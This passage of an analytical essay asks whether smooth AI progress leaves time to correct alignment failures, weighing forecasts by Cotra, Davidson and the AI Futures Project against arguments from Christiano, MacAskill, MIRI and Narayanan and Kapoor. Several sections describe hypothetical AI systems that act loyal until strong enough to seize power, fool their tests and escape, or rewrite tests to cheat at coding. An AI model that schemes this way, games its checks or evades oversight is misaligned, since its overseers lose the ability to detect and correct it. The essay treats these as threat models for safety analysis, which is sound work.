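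Cotra's own analysis gives a reason to doubt that the next doubling will come as easily. Progress comes from more computing power for training as well as from better algorithms, so the pace of algorithmic progress must more than double for overall progress to double. Better algorithms in turn require both research labour and computing power for experiments. If these two inputs matter about equally, doubling the pace of algorithmic progress takes four times the labour. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Cotra estimates that AI may now be making Anthropic's researchers about ten times as fast, the speedup needed to double overall progress. Staff report a similar gain, of about twelvefold. If each further doubling of the pace needs several times more labour, the time between doublings will shrink only if AI adds that labour faster each time.

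### Davidson's three-year takeoff

Davidson's 2023 forecast also divides a distance by a speed. The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* call the distance the difficulty gap. It is how much more effective compute developers need to train an AI that can automate all economic tasks than to train one that can automate 20% of them. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. The speed is how quickly the effective compute in the largest training runs grows.

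| Case | Difficulty gap, in orders of magnitude | Orders of magnitude gained a year | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 1 | 2 | 6 months |
| Median | 3.5 | 1.3 | about 3 years |
| Conservative | 8 | 0.5 | 16 years |

Davidson's longest takeoff is 32 times as long as his shortest. A factor of eight comes from his uncertainty about the size of the gap AI had to cross, and the remaining factor of four from his uncertainty about how fast AI would cross it.

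Davidson based his estimate of the speed on the previous decade, when effective compute grew by about one order of magnitude a year. Higher spending contributed 0.5 of that, better algorithms 0.4 and cheaper computing 0.1. During takeoff, he expected growth in spending to slow to 0.3 as developers ran up against their budgets and the world's supply of chips. He expected AI to help with research and so raise the other two figures to 0.8 and 0.2, for a total of 1.3. AI's help therefore adds 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, while slower growth in spending takes away 0.2. Most of the speed in his median case was already present in the old trend, and at that rate the median gap would have taken three and a half years to cross.

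His estimate of the gap was much rougher. An AI that can do 20% of tasks might be only one or two orders of magnitude short of one that can do everything, because modest differences in brain size seem to have large effects on intelligence and automating just a fifth of a job is hard in practice. But the economy contains a huge variety of tasks, and AI is far better suited to some than to others, which suggests a gap of four to eight orders of magnitude. According to Astral Codex Ten, Davidson spread his probabilities between one and nine orders of magnitude and put most weight near four, after what Alexander calls a lot of hand-wavy considerations.

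The slides acknowledge that the 20% starting point is arbitrary, and they also give doubling times that don't depend on it. In the median simulation, world output doubles every 21 years when full automation is a decade away. The doubling time falls to 8.4 years five years before full automation, 2.4 years two years before, and 0.7 years one year before. Between two years and one year before, the doubling time for software falls even more sharply, from 1.2 years to 0.2. The figure of 1.3 orders of magnitude a year is therefore an average of a rate that rises over the period.

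Davidson called his model's result pretty fast and stressed that he had built no discontinuities into it, which is why Alexander compared it to skiing down Mount Everest. But the model assumes that progress is continuous, and the slides list this among its limitations, along with the assumption that no time passes between developing an AI and deploying it. The model is therefore good evidence about how long a smooth takeoff might last, given its inputs, but it can't support the claim that takeoff will be smooth.

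The time available for correction may also be longer or shorter than the takeoff, since people might get a clear warning well before AI can do 20% of tasks, or only long after. Davidson still expected a shorter takeoff to make correction less likely, because researchers would have less time to study systems similar to the dangerous ones, fewer alarming incidents would occur, and fewer companies and governments would get involved in time.

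The model predicted that investors would recognize AI's importance around 2034 and that human-level AI would arrive in about 2043. Within months of the report's release, Alexander thought the date for investors looked far too conservative.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

The AI Futures Project, which the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI in 2024, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. It describes AI progress that is smooth but becomes very fast. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. In 2027 they become good enough at coding to speed up AI research substantially, and the resulting feedback loop carries AI past the human level in the middle of the year and to superintelligence by early 2028. The scenario needs no secret breakthrough, because each system helps to build a somewhat better one.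 Progress looks ordinary for about two years, and then almost all the change happens within a few months.

The group has since revised its forecasts in both directions. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind the scenario had, in large part because the forecasters now expected AI to speed up research less in the years before coding was fully automated. By April 2026 they were moving back. Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" went from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). (An AI company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.)

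In August the group judged that reality was moving at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* also includes Kokotajlo's estimates that AI was making software engineers twice as fast, that the gain (the speed-up minus one) was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20. The gain therefore had to grow from 1 to 19, which is four and a quarter doublings, or about 21 months at that rate. The forecasters expected the trend to look exponential for a while and then bend upwards as coding approached full automation.

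Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) brought their dates forward sharply in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They calculated from METR's report on Anthropic that AI was making the company's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would historically have been, which put this measure five months ahead of the scenario. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. At roughly that point, a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

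Their forecast doesn't depend entirely on further acceleration. One of their methods extends the recent rate of improvement in a straight line, with no boost from automation, and still puts the superhuman researcher in July or September 2027. A version of their full model that matches the 1.7-fold figure and lets automation feed back into research gives a median of February 2027. Another simple extrapolation, based on how much faster staff say AI makes them, gives mid-2028.

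Much of the movement in both directions came from a single estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all of it. The forecasters lowered this estimate in 2025 and their dates moved years later, then raised it in 2026 and the dates moved earlier again. In August, even the most aggressive of their model's forecasts, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November. The forecasters followed the trend for a living, updated their model every few months and had plenty of data from smooth progress, but a change in the trend's slope still surprised them.

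That change would barely show on AI Impacts' scale. If capabilities at Anthropic made two years of progress in one year, the discontinuity would be one year (two years of progress minus the year that passed), a tenth of what AI Impacts calls moderate.

Davidson (2026) reads the same report more cautiously in *Updates from METR report*. He finds strong evidence that AI research will be fully automated sooner than he had thought, but only more moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. Anthropic's progress doubled without faster growth in its training compute, which counts against the view that extra research labour is almost useless without more chips. A shortage of computing power could still cap the speed-up at several times today's pace.

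With a cap like that, Christiano's intervals would stop shrinking and the 12-month sum would no longer apply. If research levelled off at eight times its old speed, each decade's worth of progress at the old pace would take 15 months. Davidson thinks acceleration "could still go either way" and is less confident of it than the AI Futures Project is. Even without acceleration, he expects the automation of AI research to make progress much faster.

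## The view that continuity helps even when progress is fast

A short correction window does the most harm if learning takes a fixed amount of calendar time. Some gradualists instead measure the opportunity to learn by how many weaker systems people can study before the first one that could take over, and by how closely each system resembles the next. By these measures, smooth progress can help even when it is very fast.

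Suppose AI becomes about a thousand times more capable in two years. Developers might get there through ten new systems, each twice as capable as the one before. Safety methods that work on one system would then have to keep working on a system twice as capable, and people would have nine systems to learn from before the tenth. Or capability might stay the same for 23 months until a single system brings the whole gain. The same methods would then have to keep working on a system a thousand times more capable, and nobody would have tried them on anything in between. Both takeoffs last two years, so any advantage of the smooth one comes from how the progress is spread over that time.

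### Using each system to help align the next

The philosopher Will MacAskill defends this view even though he expects fast progress. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, he and Moorhouse expect roughly a century's worth of technological progress in a decade once AI can meaningfully substitute for human researchers. They expect this even if AI never enters a self-improvement loop and developers stop adding computing power.

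In a 2025 review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MacAskill thought AI might go from automating AI research to true superintelligence in months or years, but he saw no good argument for a large jump along the way. He complained that the book skips the period between today's models and strong superintelligence. The forum post *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* quotes the review at length ("FOOM" is slang for an extremely rapid intelligence explosion).

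That period matters to him because developers would then have vast amounts of AI labour to spend on aligning the next models, which means getting them to pursue what people intend. They would also have a much better idea of what the first superintelligent systems will be like. He therefore replaces the question of whether humans can align a strong superintelligence with a chain of smaller questions:

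1. Can humans align or control a system just short of AGI?
2. Can humans, with that system's help, align or control AGI?
3. Can humans, with help from both, align a system somewhat beyond AGI?

*Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, which checks a list of Yudkowsky's arguments against four years of AI progress, argues that methods only have to get developers from roughly GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, then from 5.4 to 5.5, and so on. Methods that worked on GPT-3 don't have to work on GPT-5.4. AI companies describe much the same approach as "iterative deployment", though the post acknowledges that it may turn out to be a false promise.

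Dividing the climb into more steps also creates more chances to fail. If each of ten handovers works 95% of the time, all ten work only about 60% of the time. Suppose a climb of G orders of magnitude takes *n* equal steps, and a step of size *s* fails with a small probability f(s). The total chance of failure is then roughly n · f(G/n). If f(s) is proportional to *s*, the total is the same for any number of steps. If it is proportional to s², ten steps carry a tenth of the risk of one. Smaller steps therefore reduce the total risk only if the risk per step falls faster than the step size. Nobody has measured how risk varies with step size, but people can recover from failures early in the climb, which favours many small steps.

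Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, suggests that each step could be small because developers can keep training a system as its intelligence rises. He points out that nothing in foreseeable training methods requires them to align it at low intelligence and then hope that the result survives a leap to high intelligence. He compares this to breeding animals. If people were bred for friendliness, and the smartest of the friendly ones carefully ran the programme, he thinks it might plausibly break down only at a level very far beyond current human abilities. It would still break down eventually, so the comparison supports the view that alignment could last through more of the rise in intelligence, but leaves uncertain what happens at the highest levels.

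### One critical try, and what people learn before it

Yudkowsky has long argued that people must align the first truly dangerous AI on the first attempt, because nobody could try again after a failure. Christiano accused him of conflating this claim with a much stronger one, that people can learn nothing about alignment from experiments and failures before that attempt. Christiano accepts that there will be a critical first try but rejects the stronger claim. Researchers can build small models of how alignment fails, for example, and they have standards for understanding an AI's internal workings that they can't yet meet.

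The difficult case for this view is an AI that behaves well only because its developers are watching, since tests on it would reveal little. Christiano answered that researchers can study deception in advance. Solving it would let them see the other problems. If they failed, they would miss those problems, but unsolved deception would be enough to defeat them anyway. He also doubted that an AI could hide its abilities for long, because developers keep selecting for systems that do impressive things. He expected that before any system could design advanced nanotechnology, earlier ones would have done something slightly less impressive.

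Christiano expected even a gradual takeoff to take only a few years, and by 2022 he saw a real chance that the world would become unrecognisable within months of AI having a large impact on it. One commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* reports that Christiano, in a recent conversation, put the chance of a slow takeoff, by his own test, at 40%, down from about two in three in 2018. The case for learning before the critical try therefore can't depend on a slow takeoff, since its best-known advocate now thinks a slow takeoff is less likely than not.

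Christiano also conceded that developers may not use what they could learn. They can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so nothing forces them to solve it until it is too late. He thinks this makes the problem vastly harder for institutions but adds much less to its scientific difficulty.

### The 2025 exchange over "one shot"

Yudkowsky and Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), brought the dispute to a wider audience with their book, in which they write that humanity gets only one shot at the real test. Clara Collier objected in *More Was Possible* (2025), a review for the magazine *Asterisk*, that this claim assumes today's AI systems are too different from superintelligence to teach us anything. She wrote that people will have more than one shot if progress is slow and continuous, "or even relatively fast and continuous".

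Collier pointed out that AI had been improving fast but along fairly predictable lines. Yudkowsky had once expected AI to go from the intellect of a village idiot to that of Einstein in almost no time, but people have had plenty of time with systems in that range. She found it very hard to believe that, without a radical discontinuity, doom is certain or every attempt to prevent it must fail.

Harms, who works at MIRI, replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025) that "continuous" doesn't mean slow, and cited *AI 2027*, where predictable trends end in an intelligence explosion. Harms added that the book's argument doesn't depend on such an explosion. In its fictional takeover story, the AI can't improve itself much until after humanity has lost control, and the authors wrote it that way deliberately to show this.

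Harms also objected to the phrase "more than one shot", comparing superintelligence to an asteroid found too late for a second attempt at deflecting it. People could draw on everything they have learned from flying spacecraft, but they would still get only one attempt. Similarly, people can learn from failures with weaker AI, but those are failures at related goals that are probably easier. A weak AGI that tried to take over and failed might provide useful information, but nobody would have gained experience with an AI strong enough to succeed.

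Harms is right about the phrase, and Christiano would agree, since he also accepts that there is one critical try. But the asteroid analogy also supports part of Collier's point. A space programme that has deflected ten smaller asteroids has a better chance with the eleventh than one that has never launched a rocket. The disagreement is about how much better. Harms and MIRI think current work is insufficient, but deny that they think it irrelevant. Harms holds that work that aligns AI on Monday must still be relevant on Tuesday, and that a slow pace can't guarantee this.

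Replying in the comments, Collier withdrew her claim that the book depends on an intelligence explosion, but maintained that it depends on a radical discontinuity between the first AGI and everything before it. Sable, the AI in the story, thinks for 16 hours overnight and ends up with a new ability and desire to escape. Another commenter disputed this reading, arguing that Sable's drives are only a stronger form of those that already lead AI models to rewrite tests in order to cheat at coding. Collier replied that this supported her point, because if Sable is doing a more intense version of what existing models do, researchers who have studied those models should know something about how to contain it.

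That is a problem for the book, but not a decisive one. The more Sable resembles its predecessors, the more we can learn about it from them, but a safeguard that stops a weaker system can still fail against a stronger one that uses the same method. Collier's reply refutes the claim that we can learn nothing from earlier systems, but it leaves open whether we can learn enough.

She also questioned whether superintelligence and the ability to take over the world arrive together. A takeover requires solving many practical problems, some of which may depend more on data or slow experiments than on intelligence. Biologists told her that the bioengineering in MIRI's scenarios would need many rounds of real laboratory work. She therefore expects a wide range of systems that surpass human experts but can't take over alone, and she thinks much depends on how people respond during that period. If she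 is right, the gap G in the correction-window formula is wider than the book implies, and people get more systems to learn from.

Collier would have accepted a book arguing for an unacceptably high chance that everyone dies, but this one argues for near certainty. She thinks gradual progress gives a strong reason to believe that humanity *might* be fine. Both sides can be right in much of the exchange, where one shows that smooth progress doesn't guarantee safety and the other shows that it doesn't guarantee disaster.

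### What reviewers thought the book had left out

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher who liked much of the book, objected that AI will have advanced well beyond current systems by the time superintelligence arrives, and that the world will be different in ways that may affect whether attempts to align it succeed. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, couldn't find where Shlegeris said what those differences would be. MacAskill would point to the labour and experience that come from the intermediate systems.

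*What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* quotes a separate discussion in which Shlegeris asked Yudkowsky to suppose that AI progressed arbitrarily gradually. Yudkowsky maintained that huge problems would remain, because the AI's situation changes once it can take over. Shlegeris took him to mean that some crucial phenomena wouldn't appear in weaker models however hard researchers looked. This states the disagreement more usefully than asking how many shots there are, because people can look for such phenomena and see which appear early.

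Alexander recommended the book but thought it assumed a sudden jump, in which a single AI would go from harmless to frightening too fast for anyone to notice. He couldn't see the basis for that assumption.

Someone at MIRI answered MacAskill with an analogy. A ruler feels safe from a coup because his general receives only one new soldier a day. The army grows gradually, but one day it becomes large enough for a coup to succeed. Every earlier test of the general's loyalty took place when a coup would have failed, and a general who wants power and can tell that his army is still too small will act loyal until it is large enough.

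The same may be true of AI. Harms suggests that a system too weak to take over might not think about doing so, since those thoughts wouldn't help it achieve its goals. The first system to put much effort into scheming could then be the first dangerous one. Harms says it is hard to predict whether this will happen, and that the uncertainty adds to the worry, though the case doesn't depend on it.

A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* gives a numerical example in which a system's capability starts at −50, rises by one unit a month, and is dangerous only above zero. Steady progress adds no danger for 50 months, and then the danger begins to rise. The commenter imagines that GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 seem fairly harmless, GPT-6 is probably all right, and GPT-6.2 fools its tests and escapes, although the last step in capability was no larger than the others.

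So danger can rise suddenly even when capability grows smoothly, and studying many intermediate systems won't help much if they all wait, like the patient general. It would help more if some were bad at waiting. Christiano's principle that a mediocre version of an ability comes before an excellent one applies to scheming too. An early schemer might overestimate its strength and try to seize power too soon, or hide its intentions badly, and either mistake would give people something to study. Researchers can also offer an AI what looks like a chance to misbehave and see whether it takes it. But a chance to take over the world is hard to fake, and a capable AI may recognise the test.

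Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, doubts that AI has a single fatal threshold. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares AI development to climbing a ladder in the dark, where each rung brings a greater reward but the unseen top rung explodes and kills everyone. Barak responds in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* that experience with AI so far doesn't fit this picture. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because a climber who hasn't reached the top would report the same thing whether or not the top rung explodes. One reply to Barak argues that even if progress is continuous, people still have to generalise from failures they can observe to failures that kill the observer.

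*A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It*, argues that researchers who study a mind before it becomes dangerous can apply what they learn to later minds only through a theory of how minds change in between, and that nobody can fully test that theory in advance. But a series of similar systems allows partial tests, because researchers who study the fifth system can predict how the sixth will behave and then check. If their predictions held for five successive steps, that would be some reason to trust the next prediction, unless the next system is also the first that has something to gain by behaving differently.

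### Which parts of learning AI can speed up

MacAskill's chain depends on AI speeding up safety research. Christiano expected this to happen early. He thought AI would generate ideas, find problems with them and suggest changes well before it could double the pace of AI research. By the time it could double that pace, he thought, it could also greatly speed up alignment research. An intelligence explosion would then bring forward both the dangerous systems and the means of making them safe, though he didn't think this removed the problem.

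In spring 2026, *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* listed tasks that AI companies can train models on directly because the results are easy to check. They include reading records of what a model did, catching it when it games its training, and provoking behaviour that researchers worry about. Oliver Habryka replied in a comment that models were much better at software engineering and AI research than at the conceptual work that alignment needs. He thought this was because companies can train AI most easily where they can verify the answer. He said they may be able to automate AI research with verifiable tasks alone, while alignment depends more on questions whose answers can't be checked quickly.

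Another commenter disagreed, pointing to automated research that had discovered new methods of attacking language models and new ways for weaker systems to supervise stronger ones. On this view, safety research may even have an advantage, because many of its experiments need little computing power, so an automated researcher can make many more attempts. Habryka's side didn't regard these results as central examples of the work needed to align a superintelligence.

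Using an AI's ideas also raises the question of whether people can trust them. Christiano argues that checking a solution is far easier than producing one in almost every field, so people could use ideas from an AI that they couldn't have had themselves. Checking works for a proof or a piece of code, but it works less well for predicting whether a future system will stay loyal once it has a real chance to take over, because the decisive test is the critical try itself. The MIRI reply to MacAskill goes further, arguing that an AI not smart enough to notice that its own goals differ from its developers' is probably not smart enough to solve alignment.

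Jeffrey Ladish, whom Mowshowitz quotes, draws a more hopeful lesson from the time AI has spent between the intelligence of a village idiot and that of Einstein. He suggests that developers might get substantial help with safety research from agents that aren't yet strongly superhuman. Mowshowitz thinks the period when such help is available will last years rather than decades. He also thinks that today's "slow" progress is still fast enough to leave only one chance in practice, though with many clear warnings beforehand, and that people can do a lot even with months if they use them well.

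Some parts of learning will still take calendar time. Whether this is bad depends on what else has to wait. If a training run takes three months, it delays the next dangerous system as well as the next safety experiment. The laboratory work that Collier's biologists describe would slow an AI's attempt at takeover, which would give people more time. But fast progress becomes dangerous when AI capabilities can keep improving during the delay, such as while researchers take a month to decide whether they believe a result, or rival companies take a year to agree on a precaution.

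### When systems change faster than the lessons

The opening example, in which AI becomes a thousand times more capable in two years through ten doublings, assumed that people could apply what they learned from one system to the next. But in that example, a new system appears every 2.4 months. If people need six months to study a system and fix its problems, they will apply the fix to a system two or three generations later that is about 5.6 times as capable as the one they studied.

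If capability grows by *r* orders of magnitude a year and a lesson takes *T* years to learn and apply, the lesson has to hold across *r* · *T* orders of magnitude. Releasing more systems in between doesn't reduce that figure. If *r* · *T* is 0.75, for example, capability will have grown 5.6-fold by the time developers apply the remedy, even if they divide that growth into a hundred small steps.

Smoothness still helps a great deal in this example. A lesson is far more likely to hold across a 5.6-fold increase than across the thousandfold increase of the abrupt takeoff. But if the same smooth climb took six months, the first lessons would be ready only as the last system appeared, so they too would have to hold across a thousandfold increase. The benefit of continuity shrinks as progress speeds up, and it disappears once the whole climb takes no longer than a single round of learning.

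AI help changes both the rate of AI progress, *r*, and the time a round of learning takes, *T*. The table shows how many times more capable AI has become by the time people apply a lesson, for different speedups of AI progress. The baseline is tenfold growth a year and a six-month round of learning. The three cases make different assumptions about how much of the learning AI speeds up by the same factor as AI progress.

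| AI progress speeds up by | AI speeds up all six months of learning | AI speeds up four of the six months | AI speeds up none of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 3.2-fold | 3.2-fold | 3.2-fold |
| 2 | 3.2-fold | 4.6-fold | 10-fold |
| 4 | 3.2-fold | 10-fold | 100-fold |
| 10 | 3.2-fold | 100-fold | 100,000-fold |

If AI speeds up every part of learning as much as it speeds up AI progress, people stay equally far behind at any speed, so the gradualists are right that the number of months doesn't matter. But if AI can't shorten two months of each round of learning, people fall further behind as progress speeds up. At ten times the original pace, a round takes only 2.4 months, but its lessons have to hold across a factor of 100.

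The table assumes that developers never wait. If they held back each system until they had applied the lessons from the previous one, each lesson would only have to carry over to the next system, and the slowest part of learning would limit the pace of AI progress. The stepwise picture, in which humans align one system before they build the next, assumes something like this. Continuous progress provides the intermediate systems, but someone still has to decide to pause at each one.

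There is some evidence that safety methods were already falling behind in spring 2026. A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* read Anthropic's safety reports as justifying less confidence in each new model than in the last. The company's methods for detecting hidden goals relied partly on its models being unable to conceal them, an assumption that became less reliable as the models improved. The post itself emphasises that no sharp jump in capability had occurred, even though companies were using AI heavily in AI research. Both observations are consistent with progress that is smooth but too fast for safety methods to keep up.

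Few people have quantified how much the intermediate systems help. In a discussion of *The Problem*, an essay from MIRI, one participant estimated that three years of work with near-human AGI, before it became obviously superintelligent, would make an AI takeover about three times less likely. Another thought nobody could model that period with much confidence. If each round of learning takes six months, three years would allow six rounds, while a takeoff of several months would allow one at most, unless AI had also shortened the rounds.

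## The view that fast growth in inputs produces slower effects

Davidson found that effective compute, an input to AI development, was growing about tenfold a year. If capability grew at that rate, there would seem to be little time to correct mistakes. But someone can accept the trend in compute and still expect plenty of time, either because each tenfold increase in compute produces a modest gain in capability or because capable AI takes years to change anything outside the laboratory.

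### What a tenfold increase in compute buys

Suppose an AI's score on some index rises by *k* points whenever compute goes up tenfold. If compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, the score after *t* years is

S(t) = S₀ + k · t · log₁₀ g.

When compute grows exponentially, the score rises by the same number of points each year. With *k* at 6 and a starting score of 40, tenfold yearly growth in compute takes the score to 46, 52 and 58 over three years. The third year's six points need a hundred times as much additional compute as the first year's. If developers could add only as much compute each year as in the first, the yearly gains would shrink from 6 points to 1.7 and then to 1.

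Language models show a related pattern. Developers measure a model's loss, which is roughly how badly it predicts the next word of a text, and fit it with a scaling law such as

L(C) = E + A · C^(−b),

where *C* is compute and *E* is the loss that no amount of compute removes. In 2020, OpenAI researchers fitted a curve of this kind with *E* set to zero and found that *b* was about 0.05. Each tenfold increase in compute then cuts the loss by about 11%, so a loss of 3 falls to 2.67, 2.38 and 2.12. Halving it takes a millionfold increase, or six years of tenfold growth.

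A small fall in errors can still make a large difference to what a model can do, because errors accumulate over a long task. Imagine an AI that works in steps, fails a task if it gets any step wrong, and halves its error rate with every tenfold increase in compute.

| Compute | Error rate per step | Chance of finishing a 100-step task | Longest task it finishes half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 2% | 17 steps |
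| 10 | 2% | 13% | 34 steps |
| 100 | 1% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 61% | 138 steps |
| 10,000 | 0.25% | 78% | 277 steps |

The same AI system can appear to be slowing down on one measure but not on another. Its error rate might fall by 2 points, then 1, then half a point, while the length of the tasks it can complete doubles each time. Anyone who argues from diminishing returns therefore has to say which measure they mean and explain why danger depends on it.

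An index that rises steadily also reaches any fixed level eventually. If people get their first clear warning when the index is at 58 and can't undo a mistake after it passes 70, a rise of six points a year leaves them two years. The answer is the same in compute, since 12 points correspond to two orders of magnitude and compute grows by one order of magnitude a year. Diminishing returns lengthen the window only by increasing the compute needed to get from one level to the other. Davidson's difficulty gap is already measured in effective compute, so his range of one to eight orders of magnitude includes his uncertainty about returns. Slowing the growth rate as well would count diminishing returns twice.

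People who prefer to measure the gap in usefulness have to convert compute into usefulness. Suppose usefulness is proportional to C^β, where C is compute. If compute grows tenfold a year, AI takes two years to become a hundred times as useful if β is 1, nearly seven years if β is 0.3, and 20 years if β is 0.1. A low enough β would make even very fast growth in compute harmless for a long time.

### Narayanan and Kapoor on the delay between invention and use

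The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the longest delays come after AI has become capable. They argue this in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, and predict that AI will transform the economy and society over decades. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean minor.

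*AI as Normal Technology* separates the invention of new methods, such as large language models, from the products that developers build with them and from people's decisions to use those products. Organisations then have to change how they work, and sometimes legislators have to change the law. Narayanan's slides on the paper use programming as an example. A language model is the capability, an AI code editor is the product, early adopters make simple apps with it, and software becomes extremely personalised only after adaptation. Each stage has its own speed limit, and a better model doesn't remove the limits on the later stages.

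Some of these delays are mundane. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, their follow-up of September 2025, points out that hardly anyone was using "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, nearly a year after the first ones came out. Use rose sharply once OpenAI's GPT-5 began choosing the model for its users. Other delays last much longer. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the disadvantages of not modernising it have become obvious.

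Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people needn't worry so much about how fast capabilities develop, because AI does good or harm when someone deploys it, and deployment offers many points at which people can intervene. They extend this to AI that improves itself, because many limits on its power lie outside the system and it can't remove them by redesigning itself. They also say that neither a breakthrough nor a disappointing model should change anyone's opinion of their view.

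Narayanan and Kapoor draw evidence from a forecast of AI up to 2026 that Kokotajlo, who is in the opposing camp, wrote in 2021. They judge that its predictions about the technology were eerily accurate but that its predictions about social effects were mostly in the wrong direction, and they report that Kokotajlo conceded this. His forecast suggests that someone can predict a capability trend correctly and still misjudge its effects.

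Narayanan and Kapoor's case for safety is separate from their case about the economy. They argue that people can keep control of AI without first aligning it, and that this doesn't look particularly hard. Slow adoption would offer little protection against an AI that could do great harm without being widely adopted, so they rely on control for that danger.

Their position on self-improving AI has since become more guarded. In 2025 they wrote that the field was nowhere close to it and that their view didn't depend on this point. In July 2026, Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, told a machine-learning conference that the framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and named recursive self-improvement (AI automating AI research) as a possible cause. He takes that possibility seriously but isn't very worried about it, and he doubts that any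 laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

It is unclear whether a smooth acceleration would trigger this exception. Narayanan describes the discontinuity as one that makes AI's future effects look very different from its past ones. Research that gets steadily faster could do that without producing a jump large enough for AI Impacts to count as a discontinuity.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a research organisation in November that will try to measure progress towards self-improvement. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of social transformation will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. Their first tests asked AI agents to do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. They see a growing gap between AI's performance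 on open-ended tasks and on tasks whose results are easy to check, where it has advanced rapidly.

That result is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that the pace of progress at Anthropic has doubled, probably because of AI, unless AI can greatly speed up researchers before it can replace them. If it can, rejected papers are weak evidence about the pace of research, though better evidence about how far AI is from running that research alone.

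### How much people were using AI in 2026

The adoption figures support Narayanan and Kapoor so far. In *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that 25.0% of American establishments use AI, according to the US Census Bureau's business survey, up 0.4 percentage points from the previous reading. The 25.0% share is 2.3 points higher than firms had predicted six months earlier. The Census Bureau broadened its question in November 2025, so these figures can't be compared directly with those from before the change.

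More employees than businesses report at least some AI use. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* page reports that in August 2026, 53% of US employees were using AI at work at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week, and 16% daily. Among those whose employers had introduced AI, 65% said it had improved their productivity, but only 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how their organisation works. In November, Kemp (2026) reported in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, but most report no change in how much they collaborate or how much mental effort they make.

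The time that AI saves is the most useful figure for comparing inputs with effects. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* presents survey data on workers aged 18 to 64. Between the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the share of work hours in which people used generative AI rose from 4.1% to 6.3%, and the share of hours it saved them rose from 1.6% to 2.2%. The share of hours saved therefore grew by a factor of about 1.4 over those seven quarters, while an input growing tenfold a year would have grown by a factor of 56.

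At that rate, the time saved doubles roughly every four years. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) reports faster growth over a shorter period, from 1.62% in the first quarter of 2025 to 2.16% a year later, which would mean a doubling in about two and a half years. At either rate, the time saved has grown far more slowly than effective compute did in Davidson's data.

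Spending on AI has had large effects of its own. Lichtenberg cites estimates by economists at Goldman Sachs that companies worldwide will invest more than $1 trillion in AI in 2026. The economists also estimate that construction employment linked to data centres has risen 319,000 jobs above its normal trend since 2022, and they count 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. The layoff count leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave, so it probably understates the jobs AI has displaced. Even so, Lichtenberg concludes that AI currently looks more like an investment boom than a productivity revolution.

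All these surveys measure people's use of AI, so they would miss much of what AI does when it works for days without supervision. They also average across industries, although use varies widely between them and is spreading fastest in the sector that builds AI. More than 60% of computing and publishing firms use it. In the technology sector, 44% of employees use it daily, compared with 8 to 17% in most other industries.

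Surveys of ordinary workplaces understate what the most advanced users can do with AI, but benchmark scores may overstate what it has changed. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, argues that the easier a task is to measure with a benchmark, the less it tends to resemble the complicated work that professionals do.

### Gradual gains in power

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), co-founders of the AI company Mechanize, apply a similar argument to the power of AI systems in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They reject the sharp line that Yudkowsky and Soares draw between an AI too weak to defeat humanity and one strong enough to do so. They write that most technologies develop incrementally, and that there is a long continuum between having no power and being able to take over the world. Microsoft, for example, is somewhere in the middle, because nobody could easily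 shut it down but it couldn't conquer the world. They expect AI systems to pass through the same middle region, where people will see problems and correct them.

Barnett and colleagues also draw on experience with language models. Between GPT-1 and GPT-5, models became far more controllable because OpenAI released them, noticed problems and patched them, without any single solution to alignment. This is evidence that repeated correction works on systems that can't resist it. It is weaker evidence about systems in the upper part of the continuum, which they say will be able to resist control in some circumstances.

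Their other main example is genetic engineering. If parents made each generation of children somewhat more intelligent, they argue, society could watch for trouble long before the enhanced people could overpower everyone else. But human generations are more than 20 years apart. Cars and aircraft, which they also mention, became safe over many decades. These examples are slow as well as gradual, so they can't show that gradual change would be enough if it were fast.

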